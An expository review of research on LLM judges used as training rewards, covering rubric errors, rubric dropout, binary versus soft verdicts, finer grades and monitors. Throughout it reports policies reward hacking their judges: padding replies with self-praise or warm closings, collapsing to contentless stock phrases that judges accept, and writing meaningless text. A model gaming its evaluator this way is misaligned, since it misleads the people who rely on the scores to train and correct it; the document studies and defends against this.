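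Some criteria are wrong. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, asked eleven language models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question required a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no trials of preventing infection. One criterion in a model-written rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An answer asserting that figure scored 100, while an honest one scored 36.

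A model trying to exploit the rubrics gave an unsupported answer that scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 such questions, depending on which model had written the rubrics. These rates also depend heavily on how the answers are checked. For one set of 45 rubrics, three configurations of the checking model gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67% for identical answers and scores. Knowing the judge's confidence would not help with the ivermectin rubric, because the judge was applying the criterion as written.

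### A judge with a planted bias

In ordinary training it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting one themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses one judge to score the reply against its rubric and another to look for a single irrelevant feature:

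biased reward = rubric score + α b

The second judge sets b to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the sum of the rubric score and the bonus. The researchers record the two separately so they can see when the policy starts to raise the bonus at the expense of the rubric score.

They tried four features: particular words, warm closing phrases, praise of the reply itself, and a fixed three-part layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each one on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, which made eight runs. They dated the start of reward hacking to the first step at which two measures had both passed a threshold: the average bonus, and the share of top-scoring replies with the feature. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent answer:

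| Feature | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Warm closing phrases | No hacking | Step 68 |
| Three-part layout | Step 301 | No hacking |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy found a feature sooner if good replies already tended to contain it. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful replies as in unsuccessful ones, so rewarding good replies initially discouraged self-praise. In the three runs where hacking began by step 116, the odds were roughly equal in the two groups. This pattern is based on six runs, but it held when Wang and colleagues varied α between 0.3 and 1.

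Self-praise appeared late but harmed performance the most. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the rubric score alone, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. On an instruction-following test, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

The second judge's bonus is a consistent error that involves no uncertainty, so CHERRL shows that a policy can exploit a judge even when rounding plays no part. Random errors did much less harm in the coding experiment, where error rates of 30% lowered the peak score by only about two points. But a bonus of 0.5 for a stock phrase is probably larger and more reliable than the accidental biases of most judges. The rubric score also came from a language model, so it lacked the planted bias but could still have other errors.

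CHERRL can also be used to test tools for detecting reward hacking, because it is known approximately when the hacking starts. An AI agent that could compare replies from different stages of training, but couldn't see the separate scores, placed the start within 16 steps in five of the six hacked runs and 82 steps late in the other. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time detected no hacking in three of the six. Comparing replies over time helped because a warm closing phrase looks harmless in any single reply.

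### Removing criteria at random

A policy can exploit a criterion more easily if it earns the same credit at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore removed a random fraction f of each rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The reward becomes

R = Σ mₖ wₖ gₖ / Σ mₖ wₖ

where mₖ is 1 if criterion k stays in and 0 if it drops out. All the replies in a GRPO group face the same remaining criteria, since otherwise the algorithm would compare scores from different rubrics. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

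On average, dropout doesn't change which replies score above their group, but it makes some leads vary more than others. Suppose reply A beats its group's average by 10 points on a single criterion, while reply B beats it by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of dropping out, both replies keep an average lead of 5 points before GRPO rescales the rewards. But A's lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, whereas B's has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Dropout should therefore slow broad improvement less than it slows the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not an established explanation.

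They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on RubricHub prompts with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and tested the policies on other rubrics with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the largest model's score on difficult HealthBench conversations peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same replies rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. These were its average scores between steps 400 and 600:

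| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are substantial, but those in medicine may be no larger than the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran most configurations only once. When they repeated the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, it scored 23.1, which eliminates the apparent three-point gain.

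Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. The largest model's best medical score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria removed, so stopping at the peak would have worked about as well. But that requires a reliable way to recognise the peak, and the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o mini. With 60% of the criteria removed, the medical score fell slightly below the score without dropout.

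Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. This raised the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than ordinary dropout did.

The judge still made most of its mistakes with half the criteria removed. GPT-4o mini passed 37% of all medical criteria and 30% of all science criteria against the stronger judge's verdict, compared with 40% and 37% without dropout. Dropout changes which verdicts count at a given step but not how the judge reaches them. If a judge is lenient towards every criterion with two parts, it will be lenient towards whichever ones remain, and each wrong pass still earns that criterion's full weight. Dropout also cannot add a criterion the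 rubric never had. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar objection to remedies that act during training, and proposes repairing the rubric before training.

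## Judges that say only whether an answer matches the reference

When a question has a known answer, the judge's task is much simpler than marking a rubric. The judge reads the question, the reply and a reference answer, then outputs yes if the reply's final answer matches the reference and no if it doesn't. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), there is no reference, so the judge has to work out whether the reply is right.

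A program with fixed rules can also compare answers, but it often rejects correct answers in a different format, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers for mathematics. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers. A language model handles varied wording better, but a policy can learn to fool it.

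### The same judge with a binary and a soft reward

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, computed two rewards from one judge. The judge sees the question, the reference answer and the last line of the reply, and produces a verdict c:

binary reward = 1 if c is yes, 0 if c is no

soft reward = P(yes) if c is yes, 1 − P(no) if c is no

If the judge gives no probability to any other word, both cases of the soft reward equal P(yes).

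Su and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 school mathematics questions and, separately, on 30,000 college exam questions from dozens of subjects. They used three training algorithms that, like GRPO, reinforce replies with above-average rewards. One judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, and the other was a 7B model trained on 160,000 of the larger judge's verdicts. These are the percentages of test questions that the trained policies answered correctly:

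| Algorithm and judge | Maths, binary | Maths, soft | College, binary | College, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE, 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++, 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO, 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO, 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

The maths test had 9,000 questions and the college test 6,000, so two equally good policies would usually score within about 1.4 points of each other in maths and 1.6 points on the college questions. None of the maths differences is larger than 1.4 points. On the college questions, the soft reward's gains with REINFORCE and RLOO are larger than 1.6 points, while its 1.5-point loss with REINFORCE++ is just under that.

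That calculation accounts only for random variation from the choice of test questions. Training runs also vary by chance, and Su and colleagues did not repeat theirs. Across the six college comparisons, the soft reward gained 1.7 points on average, with a standard error of about 0.9, so the advantage could be due to chance. Changing the algorithm mattered about as much as changing the reward, since the best binary result, 30.3, is within a point of the best soft one.

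Su and colleagues suggest that the judge was extremely confident about maths, where answers are easy to match, and less confident about the college answers, which are more varied and harder to judge. That would explain why the soft reward made a difference only on the college questions, but they did not measure the judge's confidence.

The experiment also may not have tested rounding. The paper describes the verdict as sampled from the judge's probabilities, and if so, the soft reward only removed sampling noise. The experiment compared rounded and unrounded rewards only if the judge ran at temperature 0.

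A finer-grained reward can also be much worse. Su and colleagues tried a rule that gave 1 if the reply contained the reference answer, and a soft version that measured how many words the two texts shared. The soft version lowered maths scores by 10 to 16 points. Word overlap takes many values between 0 and 1, but it isn't the probability that an answer is correct, and it falls with every extra word, even when the reply is correct.

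### A policy that stopped answering

Qwen2.5-72B also graded the test answers in that experiment. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, but a policy that had learned to fool it in training would have fooled it in the test too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a run in which a policy did learn to fool this judge.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with REINFORCE on 30,000 questions from another collection, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy gave the same stock phrase 94% of the time, the kind that introduces a solution, and nearly all its other replies were similar phrases. None of these replies contained a solution, but the judge accepted about 90% of them. Wrong passes had built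 up gradually in the rubric runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, whereas here a single reply replaced almost all others.

A binary reward from this judge doesn't always lead to collapse. The REINFORCE run by Su and colleagues used the same policy model, judge, learning rate and number of questions, but the judge passed only 26.6% of its test answers. The judge would probably have passed far more if the run had collapsed in the same way.

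### How many judges accept an empty reply

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten contentless replies, some of them punctuation or a blank space and the others stock phrases in several languages. They paired each reply with every question in five test sets and ran the judges at temperature 0. The table gives the false-positive rate, which here is the share of these replies that the judge accepted:

| Judge | Average | Highest for one reply on one test set |
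|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| The 7B judge from Su and colleagues | 1.1% | 11.5% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Ordinary accuracy tests did little to reveal the problem. On 500 ordinary replies, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did.

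Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of such errors, give a formula that helps explain why a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide. Let r* be 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, ρ₊ the share of wrong replies that pass, and ρ₋ the share of correct replies that fail. If errors are otherwise random, then

average reward = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) r*

With ρ₊ at 0.05 and ρ₋ at 0.10, correct replies earn 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.05. Training still favours correct replies, but the difference is 0.85 instead of 1, so the policy learns more slowly. The formula assumes that every wrong reply is equally likely to pass. If one kind of wrong reply passes 90% of the time on any question, a policy that finds it can earn as much on average as it would by answering correctly.

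### Larger judges and judges that reason

Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting contentless replies. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, rarely accepted such replies, but its verdicts on ordinary replies were almost unrelated to GPT-4o's. The false-positive rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, where agreement with GPT-4o was also high, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

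Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the reply. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 88% to 0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 79% to 3% on the harder MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%. With the question included, the rate was lower on harder maths problems, at 54% on AIME, a set of competition problems. This fits the explanation, since a judge's own solution will match the reference less often when the problem is hard. But Llama 3 70B accepted slightly more contentless replies on the harder problems, so the explanation may not apply to every judge.

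The prompt and the type of reply also matter a lot. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of misleading answers to maths questions, including single symbols and meaningless text, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted such answers only 1.2% of the time on average.

Asking the judge to reason first had mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues combined reasoning with a majority vote over five verdicts, so their results don't separate the effects of the two. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 67% to 51%, but its rate on GSM8K rose from 88% to 96%. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 13% to 40%. The Llama models mostly improved.

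### Would a probability have prevented the collapse?

Rounding alone may not explain the collapse. If the judge gave the stock phrase a 55% chance of matching the reference, a soft reward would have been 0.55 instead of 1, but this would have prevented the collapse only if real attempts at an answer earned more than 0.55.

Suppose the judge gives correct replies a probability of 0.95 and ordinary wrong ones 0.05. A policy that answers 62% of questions correctly, as in the maths experiments, would earn an average soft reward of 0.61 by trying to answer, which is more than the 0.55 it would earn with the stock phrase. A policy that answers 30% correctly, as on the college questions, would average only 0.32 by trying, so the stock phrase would remain the better choice. If the judge gave the phrase a probability of 0.9, the phrase would earn more in both cases.

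An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, supports this reasoning. A checker for arithmetic answers passed any reply containing a certain word, and the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it trained with a correct checker. When the checker passed replies containing the word only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. Using the word then earned an average reward of 0.5, the same as a soft reward of 0.5. A policy with 85.6% accuracy earns much more than that by answering, but one with 30% accuracy would earn more by using the word.

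The answer therefore depends on how confident the judges were in their false passes, but Zhao and colleagues did not report the probabilities. At temperature 0, a false-positive rate of 88% means that "yes" was the more probable verdict in 88% of cases, but it doesn't show by how much. The majority votes add little information because Zhao and colleagues sampled them at temperature 0.2, which exaggerates small leads. If the reasoning made no difference, a judge that gave "yes" a probability of 0.55 would choose it in 73% of samples, and the majority of five would be "yes" 88% of the time.

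Still, the evidence suggests that the judge's errors were confident, at least for Qwen2.5-72B on maths. If a judge were nearly undecided, its probability would probably fall above 0.5 on some questions and below it on others, but this one accepted each of the ten contentless replies on 77% to 91% of GSM8K questions. The explanation proposed by Zhao and colleagues also implies confidence. If the judge compares the reference with its own solution to an easy problem, it has good reason to be sure they match, but its probability then measures that match instead of whether the reply matches the reference. A soft reward would have passed that confidence on to the policy.

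For GPT-4o and the other judges with lower rates, the false passes may include more doubtful cases, so a soft reward might help more. A direct test would be to train against the same judge once with each reward, on the questions where the policy collapsed.

### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that changed the judge's training but kept its output as a plain yes or no. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually restated the task without solving anything. They labelled these sentences "no" and added them to the 160,000 verdicts that Su and colleagues had used. None of the ten test replies appeared among the new examples.

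A 7B judge trained on the combined data accepted 0.1% of the contentless replies on average, and at most 2.9% for any reply on any test set. Its accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary answers, was 94.5%, against 95.0% for the judge trained without the negative examples. Most of the improvement came from training on the original verdicts, which reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1% even though those verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, which was far easier to fool. The negative examples mainly lowered the rates that were still high, such as the average on NaturalReasoning, which fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

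Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the new judge. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, later trained policies against a judge they had hardened in a similar way. None of ten runs collapsed on either of two maths datasets. Before hardening, five of ten had collapsed on one dataset and three of ten on the other.

Retraining can also make a judge easier to fool. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5B judge to recognise matching answers, which made it more accurate on ordinary replies but raised its false-positive rate from 22% to 35% on answers that opened with a misleading claim of correctness. When they used the judge as a reward, its scores jumped after about 450 training steps, while GPT-4o's scores for the same replies fell steeply. The policy had learned to write single symbols or long meaningless text. The judge had been trained to accept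 more correct answers, but not to reject this kind of reply.

Another judge in their study, xVerify, gives its verdict without reasoning first. A policy trained against it did not exploit it, and its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives a misleading reply more chances to steer the judge. But xVerify was also larger and trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show that the immediate verdict made it safer. Rounding can't explain why the policy exploited only one of the judges, because both reported only hard verdicts.

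An extra check can block an exploit that developers have already noticed. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which led the judge to accept wrong actions. Adding a check on the style of the actions stopped the exploit.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) addresses exploits that nobody has noticed by auditing some replies and using the resulting correctness labels to correct the training. This correction reversed the trend in a language model whose measured reward was rising while its correctness fell. Such checks may need to be frequent. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a fully reliable checker at every second step prevented collapse, but using it at every tenth step did not. Even with the checker at every second step, the policy kept producing the word that had earned it false passes.

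## Finer grades in place of true or false

An answer to a maths problem either matches the reference or doesn't, but a reply can partly meet a rubric criterion, as the painkiller reply did when it named the interacting drugs without explaining the interaction. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often pass such partly met criteria. With three grades, the judge can award 1 for a criterion the reply fully meets, 0.5 for one it partly meets and 0 for one it doesn't meet. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a training method whose judge already does this.

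Finer grades could give the training algorithm more differences between replies to learn from, and they could reveal changes in the policy that pass/fail verdicts don't show. The evidence for these two benefits comes from different experiments.

### A grade is not a confidence

A grade measures how fully a reply meets a criterion, not how sure the judge is. A judge may be certain that the painkiller reply deserves 0.5. If the reply contained a vague sentence that might count as an explanation, the judge might be unsure whether to give 0.5 or 1.

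The judges in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of 820 problems, give two numbers for every criterion. One is the share of the criterion that the reply meets, such as 0.6 for six items out of ten. The other is the judge's confidence in that score, where 0 means a guess. GIM then multiplies the two, which loses the distinction between them. A half-met criterion judged with full confidence earns the same 0.5 as a fully met criterion judged with a confidence of 0.5.

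Averaging over the possible grades also hides the judge's uncertainty. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge that is certain of 3 and a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 both average 3. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a separate confidence from the spread of the judge's probabilities.

### How scores can change without changing a verdict

In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Jacob Cole treats each true/false verdict as a comparison between a hidden score and a cutoff. The judge passes the criterion if the score is above the cutoff, and nobody sees the score itself. Cole considers what happens if training moves every score away from the cutoff, or towards it, in proportion to its distance:

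new score = cutoff + d × (old score − cutoff)

The scores spread out if d is above 1 and bunch around the cutoff if d is between 0 and 1. No score crosses the cutoff in either case, so no verdict changes.

Suppose the cutoff for a pass is 7, and a judge with three grades also has a second cutoff at 4, above which a reply earns 0.5. With d at 2, four replies would change like this:

| Hidden score before | Hidden score after | True/false verdict, before and after | Grade before | Grade after |
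|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | True | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | False | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | False | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 2 | False | 0.5 | 0 |

The near misses have become much worse. The average true/false reward is 0.25 both times, while the average grade falls from 0.625 to 0.375.

Looking at several true/false criteria together doesn't reveal the stretch. Every verdict stays the same, so any statistic calculated from the verdicts, including the pattern of agreement between criteria, stays the same too. Each extra criterion adds information about the replies, but it also adds a hidden score that can stretch unnoticed.

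### What a second cutoff adds

The share of replies that pass a single cutoff isn't enough to determine both the average score and the spread. Suppose the hidden scores are normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. A cutoff of 7 is half a standard deviation above the mean, so 31% of replies pass. Multiplying each score's distance from the cutoff by d = 1.5 lowers the mean to 5.5 and raises the standard deviation to 3. The cutoff is still half a standard deviation above the mean, so 31% still pass.

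The second cutoff, at 4, is one standard deviation below the mean before the stretch but only half a standard deviation below it afterwards. The shares of replies with each grade therefore change:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 0.5 | Grade 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stretch | 31% | 53% | 16% |
| After the stretch | 31% | 38% | 31% |

An observer who knows the cutoffs can work out the standard deviation and the mean from these shares. The shares imply that the two cutoffs are 1.5 standard deviations apart before the stretch and 1 apart after it. The cutoffs are 3 points apart both times, so the standard deviation must have risen from 2 to 3, and the mean can then be calculated.

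Cole proves in general that if the scores are normally distributed and the cutoffs stay fixed, a criterion with at least three grades can have the same distribution of grades before and after a stretch only if d is 1, which means no stretch. Adding a fourth or fifth grade removes no further ambiguity of this kind. But if even one true/false criterion remains in the rubric, its scores can still stretch undetected.

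Without the assumption that scores are normally distributed, any change that keeps each score within its grade can stay hidden, such as a fall from 6.5 to 4.5. And if the cutoffs move, the shares can change even when the scores don't. Cole found signs of such movement during training. The largest drift unexplained by the model was about eight times the typical sampling noise on maths problems and five times on science problems.

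### Fourteen constructed changes

To test the result on real grades, Cole trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO on maths problems from MATH and college science problems from SciBench. A larger Qwen model gave each reply one of three grades on each of seven criteria. Cole fitted the hidden-score model to 8,192 early replies in each subject, then stretched the modelled scores by a factor of 1.5 on one criterion at a time, making 14 changes across the two subjects.

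With true/false verdicts, the distribution of verdicts stayed exactly the same in all 14 cases, as the algebra requires. With three grades, a statistical test detected each change in at least 96.5% of simulated trials, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Each trial used a sample of 1,024 replies, the number produced by one training step in these runs. The changes were detectable even though the judge used the middle grade only about 17% of the time overall and 7% of the time on one criterion.

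A real monitor would do worse than 96.5%, because Cole's test used the exact distributions with and without the stretch. A monitor would have to estimate what the grades should look like while the policy was also changing for legitimate reasons.

### What more grades can't reveal

Grades may change because the policy has improved. To distinguish improvement from reward hacking, Cole assumes that ordinary training changes one underlying quality, and that some criteria are more sensitive to this quality than others. A change that doesn't fit this pattern is a reason to inspect the replies.

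The pattern roughly fit MATH and SciBench but failed on HealthBench, where it predicted the grades less accurately than assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical prompts are so varied that progress happens separately on each criterion. The argument for a second cutoff doesn't depend on this pattern, but a monitor would lack a reliable baseline for normal progress on medical rubrics.

Even where the pattern fits, no number of grades can rule out that the policy might have learned a flattering or confident style that the judge mistakes for competence. If that style raised the grades on every criterion in the same proportions as real improvement, the two would look identical. Cole constructed two hypothetical policies with the same probability for each of the 2,187 possible combinations of grades on seven criteria, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Continuous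 scores would match as well, so only outside evidence, such as known answers or an independent judge, could distinguish the two policies.

It is less clear that training would produce these hidden changes. A stretch leaves the true/false reward unchanged, so a policy would learn one only as a side effect of something else. So far, the only harmful changes that look exactly like ordinary improvement are ones Cole constructed. Cole searched pools of replies for others in four ways and found none. In one search, selecting replies for their presentation also raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Cole also ran ten training runs that rewarded presentation and penalised sound reasoning, and all ten departed from the pattern of ordinary improvement.

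### Training with ratings from 0 to 10

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared policies trained with different numbers of grades, which Cole did not do. In some runs the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in others it rated each one from 0 for no match to 10 for full satisfaction. They used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and science questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B then scored the trained policies on two test sets in each subject, giving 16 comparisons of the two grading methods.

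Ratings led to a higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons, seven of the eight with the stronger judge but only three of the eight with the weaker one. The gains were small, averaging 1.1 points out of 100 with the stronger judge, and several were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In a follow-up with a 7B model as both policy and judge, ratings did better in three of four comparisons.

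The prompts also differed in a second way. The true/false prompt lists the explanation before the verdict, while the rating prompt lists the score before the explanation. Zhang and colleagues separately tested true/false verdicts that came before the explanation, which makes a fairer comparison possible. These are averages over the four test sets, out of 100:

| Policy and judge | True/false, after explanation | True/false, before explanation | Rating, before explanation |
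|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, weaker judge | 27.0 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, weaker judge | 41.2 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, stronger judge | 28.9 | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, stronger judge | 41.5 | 42.0 | 42.6 |

Ratings still beat verdicts in the same position in seven of eight individual comparisons with the stronger judge, but they lost all eight with the weaker one. Ten grades above zero seem useful only if the judge can tell them apart.

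### Reward ties

Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings partly to fewer ties, meaning pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same reward. In their example, six of eight replies earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. Eight replies form 28 pairs, and 15 of them (53.6%) are ties between the six equal replies. GRPO can still use this group for training, and each of the six gets +0.47 after rescaling. Training then steers the policy away from the other two replies but can't favor the best of the six.

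When the whole reward is a single pass or fail, all the replies to a prompt often get the same score, which teaches the policy nothing. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives the example of a prompt on which the policy succeeds 10% of the time. The chance that all eight replies to it fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

A rubric with many criteria has more possible totals, so complete ties are rarer. Zhang and colleagues found that when the judge gave true/false verdicts after an explanation, 26% to 38% of pairs were tied, but 3% to 8% of groups were tied completely. Using ratings instead reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the share of completely tied groups in seven.

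However, fewer ties don't guarantee a better policy. When the weaker judge gave its true/false verdict before the explanation, it produced more tied pairs than when it gave the verdict after, yet the resulting policies scored higher on every test. Breaking a tie helps only if the replies differ in the way the judge's scores indicate. If a weak judge gives one reply a 6 and an equally good one a 7, GRPO reinforces the second over the first even though it is no better.

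### Why less accurate ratings can still help

Ratings were not consistently more accurate than true/false verdicts. Zhang and colleagues compared both with the combined judgement of three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B, the judge whose ratings helped most, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings. With the weaker judge, ratings were more accurate in three of the four. The two accuracy measures aren't quite equivalent, since a rating one point off counts as 90% correct, while a true/false verdict is either right or wrong.

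One possible explanation is that GRPO uses only the differences within a group. If a judge rates every reply two points too high, it is less accurate, but subtracting the group's average removes the error. An equally lenient true/false judge passes near misses, so they get the same reward as complete answers.

Zhang and colleagues also found that when they repeated the same judgement, ratings agreed with each other more than true/false verdicts did in seven of eight settings. This is partly because of how they measured agreement, which counts a change from 5 to 6 as 90% agreement and a change from false to true as none. But the measure also reflects a real advantage of ratings, because a small change in a judge's opinion moves a rating only slightly but can reverse a verdict near the cutoff.

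### Judges that use only part of the scale

A finer scale adds little if the judge keeps giving the same few scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a judge gave the top score on a five-point scale in 78.9% of evaluations. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half points. All 15 scores that the study compared with other examiners' scores were either 3.5 or 7.5, so the judge was in effect grading pass or fail.

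The judge may still detect differences that its scores don't show. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two Gemini models rated descriptions of simulated Moon landings from 0 to 10, and about half of the pairs they had to distinguish were tied. The stronger model gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. When it ranked the descriptions instead, only 2.7% of pairs were tied, and its accuracy on pairs rose from 55% to 66%, with ties counted as half right.

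The range of a grading scale also affects the scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely six language models agreed with 12 people on 150 items. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions on all three scales, so the differences came from the endpoints rather than the number of grades available. Even a single middle grade can be hard to apply consistently, and *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes removing one for that reason.

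### Whether finer grades reduce reward hacking

Better test scores don't show that a policy has stopped exploiting its judge, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure exploitation separately. The closest direct test is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which replaced pass/fail credit for each group of medical criteria with four grades. Scores on the physicians' criteria did not improve, and scores on the ordinary rubrics barely changed (35.1 with four grades and 35.0 with pass/fail credit).

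Another version merged the whole rubric into one pass/fail judgement. In about two thirds of the groups, every reply then got the same score, and the score on the ordinary rubrics fell to 33.5. The score on the physicians' criteria stayed about the same, at 36.9. Losing much of the learning signal slowed progress on the measured reward without making the hacking worse.

Cole recommends both recording and rewarding the middle grade, but the argument about hidden stretches depends only on what the judge records. A developer could therefore record all three grades for monitoring and reward only full passes in training.

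## Rewards that carry the judge's confidence

Training can use a judge's confidence only if software reads it as a number and passes that number to the training algorithm without rounding it.

### Reading a probability from the answer

For a yes-or-no criterion, the usual number is again p, the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) counts every token that can express either answer and describes an ordinary verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of p.

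Some judges rarely give intermediate probabilities, so the soft output adds little. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found this with several open models. In an audit of 153 extreme verdicts, the rejected answer had a median probability of about one in ten billion. The paper therefore uses the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which separate probabilities that look the same, such as 0.999 (log-odds of 6.9) and 0.999999 (13.8). But the log-odds only stretch the scale and don't correct the judge's errors, even when it is wrong with high confidence.

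### Expected scores

The same method works with grades. An early version is d-RLAIF (direct reinforcement learning from AI feedback), from Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their usual method trained a separate reward model on an AI judge's preferences, and that model could become less reliable as the policy's replies drifted away from its training data. In d-RLAIF, the judge instead rates each new reply from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average of the grades, weighted by their probabilities:

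s = Σ i · P(i), summed over the grades i from 1 to 10

Suppose a judge gives two replies these probabilities:

| | Grade 5 | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 | Grade 9 | Most probable grade | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7 | 7.4 |
| Reply B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 7 | 6.6 |

The two replies tie if each is given its most probable grade, but A has the higher expected score. d-RLAIF then rescales the expected score to between −1 and 1, which gives about 0.42 for A and 0.24 for B.

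Human raters preferred summaries from the d-RLAIF policy 74% of the time over those from the model before reinforcement learning, and 60% of the time over those from a policy that used a separate reward model and a judge of the same size. The experiments didn't include a version with rounded grades, so they don't show how much the expected score contributed.

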